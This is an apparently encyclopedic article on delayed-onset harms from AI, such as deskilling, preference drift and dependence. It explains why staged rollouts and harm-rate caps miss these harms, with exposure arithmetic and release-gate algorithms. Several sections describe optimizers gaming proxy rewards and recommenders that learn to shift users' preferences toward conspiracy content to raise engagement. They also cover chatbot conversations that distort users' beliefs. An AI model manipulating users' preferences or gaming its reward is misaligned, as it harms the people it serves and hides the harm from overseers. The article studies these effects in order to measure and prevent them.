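# Delayed-onset harms from AI and the limits of capping the rate of harm

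## Release limits, and harms that appear months later

Delayed-onset harms from AI are changes for the worse in skills, beliefs, wants or habits that become measurable only weeks or months after people start using an AI system. Software companies commonly protect users from faulty products by releasing them in stages, starting with a small share of users, and halting the release if something goes wrong. This practice suits faults such as crashes and failed requests, which usually appear within hours or days. How well it works against delayed harms depends on how long the harm takes to appear, how long anyone takes to notice it and trace its cause, and which quantity the release rules limit.

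### Proxies, and the argument from correction

The worry about slow harm starts with how developers train or tune an AI optimizer to raise a measured score, such as user approval or time spent in an app. The score is a proxy for what the developers or users want but cannot measure directly. A proxy may track the real goal well until someone optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Marilyn Strathern gave his point the wording most people now know as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

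Chatbot training has the same weakness. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to score highly on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a better one.

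Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a feed that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four goods: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are finite, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives 5 to each good, for a total of 20. But the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy that the feed optimizes. Spending the whole budget on those two yields about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1, and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being. In the simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, so a tester who saw only the early part of the curve would approve the feed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that optimizing any fixed proxy that omits something people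 care about eventually leaves them worse off without limit, provided that extreme states of the world are either impossible or bad and that an omitted good can fall low enough.

A proxy can be corrected over time, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this too. At regular intervals of length δ, a human looks at the state of the world and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. Near the present state, improving a proxy made up of the goods that people currently care about most also makes people better off. If the system moves no faster than speed ε, it can travel at most εδ between two checks, and if that distance keeps it within the region where the proxy works, every round brings an improvement. (The proof also assumes that the system wastes no resources. Without that assumption, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.) On this argument, the damage from a bad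 proxy is limited to what happens before the next correction.

The model assumes, however, that the human sees the whole state up to the present moment. If the human's information is out of date by a time L, the system can move as far as ε(δ + L) beyond the last state that anyone saw. Checking more often reduces δ but not L.

The reply has some experimental support. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model against a reward model, gathered new preferences on its latest answers, retrained the reward model, and ran this cycle four times. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges. Over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round, though gains tapered off after the third and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth. This is fair evidence for correction when the judge scores each answer immediately,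 but the experiment could not test answers that look good at first and turn out badly six months later.

Other theorists doubt that developers can prevent the problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that developers can typically patch an objective once they have identified a failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They are concerned with catastrophe from very capable systems, but the point about patches also applies to milder damage. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know beforehand at what point optimization will break a proxy, and call for a limit on optimization itself. Developers who set no such limit can correct a failure only after observing it, so it matters a great deal how soon the damage becomes visible.

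### How a staged release contains a fault

Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe how Uber releases new software features in stages. In their template, a new feature reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and, on the fifth day, everyone. For the first four days, an equally large control group keeps the old version. The system compares the two groups on measures such as app crashes, successful logins and orders. If the new version does significantly worse, the system alerts the developers, and they or the system can turn the feature off.

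The check between two stages is called a release gate, and this kind of automatic stop is called a circuit breaker. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated releases with an inserted fault that shifted a key measure by about 5% on average. The method detected the fault in at least 97% of the runs, after an average of 44 to 63 hours depending on the schedule and the data.

Engineers use "blast radius" to mean how much damage a fault can do before someone stops it. Brooker (2022) points out in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* that releasing in steps reduces a fault's blast radius but doesn't change its probability. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the arithmetic for a "canary", a small, temporary trial of a new version on live traffic. If a fault breaks 20% of the new version's requests, the overall error rate is 20% after a full release, but only 1% if the new version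 gets 5% of traffic.

The method has a good record on faults that appear quickly. Slack's *Deploy Safety* traces 73% of the workplace-messaging company's customer-facing incidents to its own changes. The company aimed to detect and repair faults automatically within 10 minutes, and to catch a bad release before it reached 10% of its machines. By January 2025, hours of customer disruption had fallen 90% from their peak in early 2024, with the sharpest improvement after Slack introduced automatic rollback.

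All this strengthens the argument from correction. Checks are frequent, the fault shows up in the first data, and switching the feature off usually ends it. Until then, a staged release limits how many people encounter the fault.

Brooker also says the practice assumes that problems become visible some time after release and, less obviously in his view, that this time is short enough for a pause between steps to catch a significant share of them. Subtle faults may take longer to appear than a team is willing to wait. For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google's engineers similarly require the canary to last at least as long as one unit of work. For a student who writes essays with a chatbot, the comparable unit might be a school term.

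### Onset, detection and repair

Three delays lie between exposure and correction. Onset latency is the time from a person's first exposure until the harm could be measured. Detection lag is the time from then until someone has established that the harm exists and what caused it. Repair lag is the time from then until someone stops or corrects the cause. In Uber's simulations, onset was practically immediate, detection took about two days, and repair meant turning off a feature flag.

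In a contrasting hypothetical case, a writing assistant weakens its users' ability to write without it, and the loss first becomes measurable after three months. Researchers need another six months to establish the loss, and the company needs one more to change the product, so the change comes ten months after the first users were exposed. Better studies could shorten the research and better engineering could speed up the change, but more monitoring cannot detect the loss before it becomes measurable.

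A staged rollout can lengthen the time it takes to detect a harm. Uber's template reduces the control group to zero on the fifth day, so if a harm emerges in the fourth month, analysts have no unexposed group for comparison. They would have to compare the same users before and after the release, a method Google's engineers call risky even over a few days because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. Some outcomes are slow to measure even in conventional software. Slack's team had to wait three to six months to see the full effect of each of its safety projects.

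Brooker notes that rolling back a faulty program does not undo the data corruption or leaks it caused. Users' skills and beliefs are more like the data than the program, so withdrawing the writing assistant prevents new exposure but does not make up for the practice they have missed.

### The harms in question

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, offer a taxonomy of such effects for chatbots. Mitchell works at Google, as do several of the co-authors. They define longitudinal effects as impacts that become more pronounced, or surface at all, only as a person's interaction with the system continues, and sort them into socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic and clinical risks. Four kinds of harm from that taxonomy matter most for release limits:

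- Preference drift is a gradual change in what people want, caused by the system that serves them.
- Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool for it.
- Epistemic effects are distortions in what people believe or in how they come to believe it.
- Dependence is reliance on the system, emotional or habitual, that a person finds hard to give up.

| Harm | Place in the taxonomy of Mitchell and colleagues | Why it takes time to show |
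|---|---|---|
| Preference drift | Epistemic, as "value and goal drift" | Tests that assume fixed preferences miss it; it is observable only over developmental time |
| Deskilling | Cognitive, with the offloading of reasoning and memory | Skill decays through lack of practice, which no single session reveals |
| Epistemic effects | Epistemic: reinforced delusions, converging ideologies, persuasion spread across sessions | Small shifts compound, and a long conversation history raises risks that are absent from brief exchanges |
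| Dependence | Socio-affective (emotional reliance) and clinical (compulsive use) | It needs sustained use, and the rate of use escalates |

The taxonomy sorts possible harms but does not estimate how common they are, which requires trials and field studies. Mitchell and colleagues also note that people's goals shift over months because of age, circumstances and events unrelated to a chatbot. A change in what users want therefore does not prove preference drift unless researchers have compared those users with similar people who did not use the system.

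### Three ways a harm can look late

"Late" covers several situations that call for different remedies, and the definition by Mitchell and colleagues takes in at least two of them.

Some harms start late. A person might use a companion chatbot for months with no ill effect and be harmed only when it begins to replace friends. More sensitive measurement in the first month would not detect this harm, because it has not begun. The options are to wait, or to find a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome.

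Other harms build up from small amounts. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, give the example of slightly biased answers, where one answer has little effect but repeated exposure may shape how someone makes high-stakes decisions such as hiring. Such harms can in principle be detected early, but only with a large sample. In the formula that Zhao and colleagues use, the sample needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. A harm that grows steadily is a tenth as large after one week as after ten, so detecting it in the first week takes about a hundred times as many people. A rule that keeps the number of users small therefore makes early detection harder.

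Some harms are present from the start but nobody measures them, so onset latency is close to zero and the whole delay is detection lag. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that most safety tests score a model's outputs and leave out the effect on the person reading them. Finding manipulative language in an answer, for instance, does not establish that it changed anyone's decision. A dashboard of logins and orders would not reveal a lost skill even after ten years, but an unassisted test, which measures a person's performance without the AI, might reveal it within days.

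### Limits on harm, on people and on use

Release rules can limit three quantities. A harm-rate cap halts or slows a release when observed harm per unit of time passes a limit, as Slack's automatic rollbacks do. An exposure cap limits how many people, or how many new people per week, a system may reach, as Uber's 1% stage does. A dose cap limits how much one person may use the system, for example with a daily message limit.

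Delay affects the harm-rate cap most, because the cap cannot trigger until harm has appeared and been detected. It can even speed up a harmful release. In one method that Zhao and colleagues describe, developers set a tolerable loss, such as lost trips from no more than 1,000 users, and use the data so far to calculate how many more people the next stage may include. As days pass with no visible loss, the estimate of harm falls towards zero, its uncertainty narrows, and the permitted stage grows, up to half of all users. This is sensible for a fault that shows within hours, but if a fault first shows in the fourth month, the method expands the release faster during the weeks before anyone can see the harm.

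An exposure cap works without any measurement of harm, but only while the company keeps it in place. Companies normally lift it, and Uber's template does so within five days, so the cap's value against late harm depends on what the gate checks before each increase. A dose cap also works without measurement, and it suits harms that accumulate with use, though by slowing their build-up it may delay their detection. It does less against harms that a small amount of use can cause.

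For AI products, do these kinds of caps reduce harm that nobody can yet observe, and by how much? Can a release gate stay closed long enough for the harm to appear before the product reaches everyone?

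## How much late harm a cap can prevent

A late harm can reach everyone who starts using a product before someone corrects the fault. A cap can slow the arrival of new users or limit how much each of them uses the product, but it can't make the harm appear sooner.

### The exposure formula

Suppose that r people start using a product each week, and that the onset latency, detection lag and repair lag of its harm are L₁, L₂ and L₃ weeks. New people keep joining throughout, so the number exposed before correction is

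N = r × (L₁ + L₂ + L₃).

If the product has N users and harms a fraction h of them, not counting those who would have suffered the same harm without it, it harms h × N people.

Imagine a study chatbot that gains 1 million new users a week. Among its users, 12% fail an unassisted writing test, compared with 10% of similar students who don't use it, so the chatbot harms an extra 2% of its users. The difference first appears after 26 weeks of use, and the company takes another 8 weeks to detect and fix the fault. By then, 34 million people have used the chatbot, and 680,000 of them are, or will be, worse off.

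The figure of 680,000 applies if correction comes too late to help anyone who has already started using the chatbot, as when a short exposure is enough to cause the harm later. If the harm instead requires 26 weeks of continued use, and correction stops that use, only the 8 million people who joined in the first 8 weeks have reached that point by week 34, and the chatbot has harmed 160,000 of them. For most harms, the number is probably between these two figures.

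The formula and the example are original to this reference, but they have a close parallel in online learning, the theory of algorithms that make repeated decisions and learn from the results. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) analyzed how late results affect an algorithm's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best fixed choice in hindsight. When outcomes come from a stable random process, delay adds a term to the regret that depends on the largest number of results outstanding at once. With r decisions a week and a constant delay, that number is r times the delay, as in the formula above. A later refinement, *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), describes the added term as growing with the number of missing observations, regardless of the length of the whole process.

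This is mildly reassuring, because a one-time addition to regret matters less the longer a product lasts. But late harms may break the conditions behind this result. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies regret instead of adding to it when outcomes can change arbitrarily over time, and a chatbot whose underlying model changes every few months is arguably closer to that case. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) again finds that delay adds to regret, but its result requires the delay to be independent of the loss. A product that pleases people today and harms them in six months violates that condition, since the good results arrive first.

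### What each cap does to the total

In the example, the measured harm rate is zero for 26 weeks. Harm then appears at 20,000 new cases a week, so a cap of 10 cases and a cap of 10,000 would be exceeded at almost the same time. Even if detection and repair were instantaneous, 26 million people would already have used the chatbot. The delay in onset alone therefore accounts for about three quarters of the exposure.

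Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, note that analysts of online experiments "routinely impute the outcome as zero" for anyone whose outcome has not yet arrived. They defend the practice as a correct way to measure how much has happened so far. It does not show which version will turn out better, and they warn that this can depend on how long one waits. For example, an advertising campaign may look better early than it does later because it brings purchases forward but reduces their value or number. Early results would mislead an analyst in the same way about a chatbot with immediate benefits and late harms.

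Faster detection helps somewhat. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) proposes software that sorts social media posts in which people describe harm from AI, so researchers don't have to wait for formal incident reports. Its speed depends on how soon people post about what happened to them. If such monitoring cut detection and repair from 8 weeks to 2, exposure in the example would fall by 18%, from 34 million to 28 million. But many users would not notice that their writing had become worse, so they would not post about it.

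An exposure cap reduces the total in direct proportion. Halving the weekly intake halves both the number exposed and the number harmed, but leaves the 34 weeks unchanged. The company could also admit the first million users, close the door and wait. That would limit the harm to 20,000 people, at the price of 34 weeks' delay in whatever good the chatbot does for everyone else. (Whether such a wait is worth its cost depends on the size of those benefits.)

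| Policy in the example | People exposed | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 34 million | 680,000 |
| Harm-rate cap, with instantaneous detection and repair | 26 million | 520,000 |
| Exposure cap of 500,000 new users a week | 17 million | 340,000 |
| Stop after the first million and wait | 1 million | 20,000 |

A steady intake is an optimistic assumption for a popular product. If the number of users doubles every 8 weeks, it grows by a factor of 2^(34/8), or about 19, over the same 34 weeks. Each additional 8 weeks of delay then doubles the number of people exposed, whereas under a steady intake it would add 8 million. Halving the initial number of users offsets only 8 weeks of growth. A cap set as a share of all users is even weaker, because it admits more people as the user base grows.

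### What a larger sample can and cannot buy

Large companies have very many users, and it is natural to hope that a big enough sample would reveal the harm early. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule of thumb for checking this. To compare two groups, each needs about

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

people, where d is the difference in rates to detect and p is the average of the two rates. Lehr intended the rule for a test with an 80% chance of finding a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

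For the chatbot, which raises the failure rate from 10% to 12%, p is 0.11 and d is 0.02, so each group needs about 3,900 people. A much rarer harm, such as a psychiatric crisis whose rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, needs about 240,000 per group. Either study fits within the first week's intake. If half the users stopped using the chatbot early and escaped harm, the difference in failure rates would shrink to one percentage point and each group would need about 15,000 people, which would still fit.

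Time is therefore the constraint. Before onset, d is zero and no sample is large enough.

By the same arithmetic, a company could cap exposure at 3,900 users and probably still detect the two-point rise, if it also enrolled an equal comparison group and waited 34 weeks. This would harm about 78 people, whereas learning the same thing from the first million users would harm 20,000. The study would be too small to detect an increase in rare psychiatric crises, though, because 3,900 users would produce less than one extra case on average.

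Real harms do not all appear on the same day, so early cases can give some warning. Suppose that one in a hundred of the people whom the chatbot will eventually harm shows the loss within four weeks. The early excess is then 2 in 10,000. Detecting it against a background failure rate of 10% would take about 36 million people per group. If the background rate were only 1 in 10,000, about 80,000 per group would be enough. Early cases can therefore reveal a rare and distinctive harm, but they are too few to reveal a slight worsening of a common problem.

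Standard advice on how long to run an experiment, by contrast, favors adding users over adding days. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, measured how much more precise estimates became as a YouTube experiment continued with the same users. Compared with a single day, 14 days narrowed the margin of error by only 24% for daily active users and by 58% for crashes. A new set of users every day would have narrowed each margin by 73%. Additional days add less information than additional people because each person tends to behave similarly from day to day. Li and Yu conclude that doubling the number of users, for example, increases statistical power at least as much as doubling the experiment's length.

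Their result assumes "no learning effects", meaning that the relative difference between the two groups is the same on every day of the experiment. That is reasonable for a crash, but a delayed harm makes the difference change over time. A team that followed the advice would get a precise estimate of the effect in the first week and could still miss a harm that appears later. Zhao and colleagues similarly caution that a feature may have flaws even if their monitoring system raises no alert, because the sample may be too small. Their remedy is a larger sample at the next stage, which exposes more people to a late harm without detecting it any sooner.

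### An algorithm that speeds up while harm is pending

A more careful kind of staged rollout sets a limit on total harm and lets the data determine how fast to go. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balance Risk and Reward*, worked out such a method at Harvard and LinkedIn. It resembles the risk-based schedule at Uber, and proceeds as follows:

1. The developers choose a harm budget B, the largest total loss they will accept across everyone who receives the new version, and a risk tolerance δ, the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it.
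2. They divide the tolerance among the stages. If stage t gets Δₜ, the product of all the terms (1 − Δₜ) must be at least 1 − δ. With a tolerance of 5% and ten equal stages, each gets about 0.5%. They may also hold back part of the budget for later stages.
3. After each stage, the algorithm updates its posterior, which is its estimate of the average outcome under each version together with the remaining uncertainty. If individual outcomes have variance σ² and the prior variance was σ₀², then after M outcomes the variance of the estimate is 1 / (1/σ₀² + M/σ²). It shrinks as M grows.
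4. The algorithm predicts the cumulative loss if the next stage adds m people to the new version. It picks the largest m for which the chance of exceeding the budget stays within Δₜ, which requires only the solution of a quadratic equation. The most it will allow is half of the arriving users. If no m qualifies, it admits nobody.
5. The developers run the stage, record the outcomes and return to step 3.

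The method works well on the problem it was built for. Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of several types of data. For four types, the release exceeded its budget between 1.2% and 1.5% of the time, within the 5% tolerance. For a fifth, in which the new version became worse by one unit at every stage, it did so 18.28% of the time. Li and colleagues expected this, since the algorithm uses the results of past stages to choose the size of the next. In their analysis of changing outcomes, they assume that effects improve or stay roughly constant.

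In that fifth simulation, each stage's harm at least became visible during the stage. A harm that is still pending causes a worse failure. The following calculation, again original to this report, illustrates this with the paper's formulas. It uses the settings of the paper's simulations: 500 arrivals per stage, an outcome variance of 10, a vague prior with variance 100, a budget of 500 units and a tolerance of 5% over ten stages. The new version harms each user by one unit. The calculation removes chance by setting every group's average outcome to its expected value. The table gives the number of people the algorithm adds at each stage.

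| Stage | Harm visible at once | Same harm, still pending and recorded as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | about 140 | about 205 |
| 3 | about 140 | 250 (the maximum) |
| 4 | about 35 | 250 |
| 5 | about 10 | 250 |

When the harm is visible, the release has nearly stopped by the fifth stage, with about two thirds of the budget used. If the harm is still pending, roughly 970 people have the new version by then, and their eventual losses will total almost twice the budget. The algorithm is still admitting the maximum number at each stage because, as in Uber's schedule, each stage with no recorded harm narrows the uncertainty and so permits a larger one.

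The obvious repair is to leave people out of the calculation until their outcomes are complete. The study chatbot's second stage then can't begin until week 26 at the earliest, so the repaired algorithm becomes a rule to wait.

Statisticians who design cancer drug trials have looked for ways to shorten such waits. *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2020) reviews trials that raise the dose step by step while watching each patient for severe toxicity, often for 28 days. Conventional designs wait until every patient treated so far has completed that window. Newer designs use partial follow-up, so a patient who has gone 14 days without severe toxicity counts as partial evidence that the dose is safe. For safety, these trials add rules about pending results. One rule forbids any increase until at least one patient at the current dose has completed the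 window without severe toxicity. Another suspends enrollment whenever too many results are outstanding.

In Zhou and Ji's simulations, a conventional trial lasted 594 days on average. One of the faster designs took 435 days, but about 38 in every thousand of its dosing decisions were more aggressive than the complete results would have justified. That figure rose to 62 per thousand when most of the toxicity came in the last quarter of the window. A stricter design, which suspended enrollment whenever there was any chance of such an error, made none and still took about 9% less time than the conventional trial.

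Handling pending results cleverly can therefore recover some of the time spent waiting, but only a little if the trial must avoid rash decisions altogether. Zhou and Ji saw no need to simulate a longer observation window because, once time is rescaled, it is equivalent to faster enrollment. This agrees with the exposure formula, in which only the product of rate and delay matters. Trial designers can set the observation window in advance from experience with similar drugs, but for a chatbot release, nobody yet knows the right window for detecting a loss of writing skill.

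### When one person's use affects another

Li and colleagues state in a footnote that their method assumes no interference, meaning that each person's outcome does not depend on whether anyone else has the new version. The exposure formula relies on the same assumption because it multiplies the number of users by a fixed rate of harm.

Interference is common on online platforms. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in a LinkedIn marketplace in which the measured benefit of a change shrank as the company extended it to more participants. In a marketplace, an advantage over competitors disappears once they all have it. The researchers expect the opposite pattern in social networks, since people comment more when they see their friends comment.

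When some people use a chatbot, the change in their beliefs and norms can also harm the people around them, and a comparison between users and non-users can miss this harm entirely. Suppose that using the chatbot raises a person's risk of some harm by 2 percentage points, and that living among people who all use it adds another 3, or proportionally less if fewer people use it. (Perhaps classmates stop reading drafts for one another.) When half the population uses it, users are 3.5 points worse off than they would be without the chatbot, and non-users are 1.5 points worse off. The difference is 2 points, as it was at the 1% stage. After a full release everyone is 5 points worse off, and no comparison between users and non-users along the way would have predicted it. Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, use a similar linear model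 and warn that estimates from the first period of a rollout may not extrapolate to the last.

Both groups of researchers use the rollout itself as evidence. Han and colleagues look at people whose own version stayed the same from one stage to the next, and test whether their outcomes changed as more of those around them received the new one. Boyarsky and colleagues fit competing models of interference on all stages but one and check which model best predicts the stage they left out. Both methods suit effects that appear within a stage, but with daily stages and a 26-week onset, the rollout would be over before anyone's outcome had changed. Running one experiment for longer doesn't solve the problem either. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) acknowledges that its 17-week experiment, which compared individual users, captures the direct effect on those users but misses spillovers.

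The evidence that AI products cause this kind of interference is still thin. Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help in online mental health support groups, expected widespread use to make members doubt who had written any comment, even one written unaided, but the study didn't measure this effect. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) offers only a conceptual account of how beliefs that people take from an AI might spread through their social groups. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) tested for interference directly by giving some patients access to a chatbot and then examining other patients of the same physicians who had no access. Those patients fared no differently from the patients of physicians who had met no chatbot users. This result doesn't rule out interference with norms, because physicians with settled habits may be harder to influence than teenagers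 working out what counts as cheating.

If such effects do spread, the value of an exposure cap depends on how strongly they spread. If each affected person passes the effect on to k others on average, and k is below 1, the total number affected is N / (1 − k), where N is the number exposed. With k at one half, 34 million people exposed would lead to 68 million affected, and a cap that halves N would still halve the total. Once k reaches 1, the effect can keep spreading without the product, and neither capping exposure nor withdrawing the product reliably contains it. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), a proposed framework for governing AI, lists exposure caps among the safeguards against behavior that cascades through imitation, but this arithmetic supports that advice only when imitation is weak.

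Some norms may change for the worse only once a large share of a community uses the product. A 1% cap would completely prevent that harm while in place, but the trial would provide no evidence about what happens at 50% use.

### Limits on each person's use

How much harm a dose cap prevents depends on how harm varies with use. A rule could, for example, halve everyone's daily use of the study chatbot from two hours to one.

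If daily use below some threshold does no harm, the number of cases the rule prevents depends on that threshold. The rule prevents all 680,000 cases if the threshold is 90 minutes and none if it is 45 minutes. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell which result to expect, and it won't find out until week 26 at the earliest.

If risk is proportional to use, each hour of daily use adds the same amount of risk, so the total harm depends only on the total hours of use across the population. Halving each person's use halves the harm, to 340,000, as halving the number of users would. If the company uses the computing capacity it saves to serve twice as many people, the benefit disappears.

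In a cumulative relation, the least intuitive kind, harm sets in when a person's total hours of use reach some limit. This takes 26 weeks at two hours a day, and 52 weeks at one hour a day under the dose cap. With the cap, the company learns of the harm 26 weeks later and corrects it in week 60, after 60 million people have started using the chatbot. If correction stops the accumulation, the people already past the limit are the 8 million who joined in the first 8 weeks. They account for 160,000 cases, the same number as without the cap, which only delays the harm and its discovery by half a year.

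Recovery changes this conclusion. Suppose a fixed proportion of the accumulated damage fades each day, as might happen if people regain some of their skill through ordinary practice. The damage then levels off at an amount proportional to daily use. If the half-life of the damage is shorter than the original onset latency, which is 26 weeks in the example, a dose cap that halves use keeps the damage below the limit and prevents the harm permanently. If the damage fades more slowly than that, the cap only delays the harm. This result, like the other dose calculations, is original to this report. It makes the speed of recovery one of the most useful things a trial could measure.

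None of these relations is established for chatbots. Zhou and Ji write that drug trials assume toxicity rises with the dose. For AI, the evidence so far is mostly correlational. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) cites two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, with the most isolated participants driving the pattern. Heavy use may have harmed these people, in which case a dose cap would help them. They may also have turned to the chatbot because they were already lonely, in which case a cap would not address the cause. A randomized trial that assigned people to different amounts of use could distinguish these explanations if it lasted longer than the onset latency.

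## Models of how optimizers shift what people want

In the study chatbot example, users lost a skill because they stopped practicing it. Preference drift can come from the optimization itself, since changing what a person wants is sometimes the easiest way for a system to raise its score. Theorists have modeled this mostly for recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, videos or products each user sees. If such models were accurate enough, a developer could estimate the drift before release.

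### Why some preferences raise the score

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences yield more engagement than others, perhaps because more content exists to satisfy them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. For example, a viewer devoted to one well-stocked genre will click on almost anything in it, while a viewer who enjoys a little of everything is harder to predict. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning learns through trial and error to raise total engagement over a long run of recommendations. If certain sequences of videos tend to leave viewers with tastes that yield more engagement, training will favor those sequences. This can happen without anyone telling the system to change viewers, and without the system having an explicit notion of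 a preference.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a toy example. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But that video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns the system 100 points, so it breaks even on the second and is ahead from the third. They prove a more general result for a simple setting in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return from the second to the first. If the second set allows a higher average score, an optimal system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change, because it takes a single loss in exchange for a gain that recurs indefinitely.

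Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. In another example from the 2024 paper, clickbait attracts attention now but erodes a viewer's trust later. A system that considers only the next click chooses clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead avoids it.

### When the changed user approves

The argument from correction assumes that someone will look at the results and replace a bad proxy, but preference drift can change what that person wants. Before his conversion, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy videos, even if he comes to believe them. Afterwards he always wants to see them, so he would report being satisfied in a survey. Carroll and colleagues note that retraining the system on his latest ratings may not help either, because he may ask for more of the same.

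Deskilling is easier to detect than a shift in what people want. An unassisted test can show that a student's writing has deteriorated, but users whose preferences have shifted rate their satisfaction by those new preferences. A harm-rate cap that responds to complaints or poor ratings might therefore never trigger, however long the company waits.

Ratings from real users give some support to this worry. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up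 more often than the baseline. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude said they regretted it. Most users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed still held those beliefs.

These data cannot show that anyone's preferences drifted, because the researchers examined each conversation in isolation and mostly scored the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer. Still, the findings make it hard to treat high approval as evidence of safety.

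Measuring over a longer period does not necessarily solve the problem. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) recount in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* how recommender companies moved from counting clicks to tracking whether users kept coming back. People who find a product hard to give up also keep coming back, so retention can rise along with dependence.

### Forecasting drift before release

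The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues proposes to estimate how a recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it, and to compare that change with one that seems acceptable. The method represents a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and describes each item x in the same way. The item's value to the user is the product uₜ·x, which is large when the two match. The user sees a selection of items and picks one, with a probability proportional to

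(item's share of the selection) × exp(β uₜ·x).

The higher β is, the more reliably the user picks the best match. Nobody can observe uₜ directly, so the method infers it from records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what they chose:

1. Developers train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from that user's history. The choice formula turns each estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.
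2. The new recommender picks a selection for a simulated user with that history.
3. The network and the choice formula generate the user's choice, which joins the history.
4. Developers repeat steps 2 and 3 over many steps and many simulated users, which gives a forecast of how preferences would evolve under the new recommender.

For comparison, Carroll and colleagues define two "safe shifts". In one, users keep their initial preferences. In the other, preferences change as they would under a recommender that picks items at random, which serves as a stand-in for having no recommender. The distance between the forecast and a safe shift is

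D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)],

where xₜ is the item the user chose under the new recommender. D is the extra value that the chosen items have for the person the user has become, compared with the person the user would otherwise have been. A conspiracy video worth 100 to the converted Bob and −100 to the original Bob adds 200 to the distance each time he watches one.

Developers can also build the comparison into training. A "penalized" recommender maximizes the sum of three equally weighted values, which measure how well its chosen items satisfy users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under a random recommender.

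Testing this requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues simulated the people too. Their artificial users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy, an assumption adapted from an economic model. The users began with similar tastes, but some tastes led to more predictable choices than others, so a recommender could gain by changing their tastes. The table compares long-horizon recommenders, which maximize engagement over the whole run, with short-horizon ones, which maximize only the immediate result.

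| Recommender | Value to users as they became (engagement) | Value to users as they began | Value to users as a random recommender would have left them | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

A company that looked only at engagement would release the first recommender. That recommender shifted users' tastes into one narrow range, and what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original standards.

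The short-horizon recommender also shifted users. Subtracting the columns gives a distance of about 3.7 from either baseline, compared with 7.6 and 8.6 for the long-horizon recommender. On these numbers, a company that avoids long-term optimization might halve the drift but would not eliminate it.

The penalty worked much better, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, though it is about 30%, which many companies would consider large.

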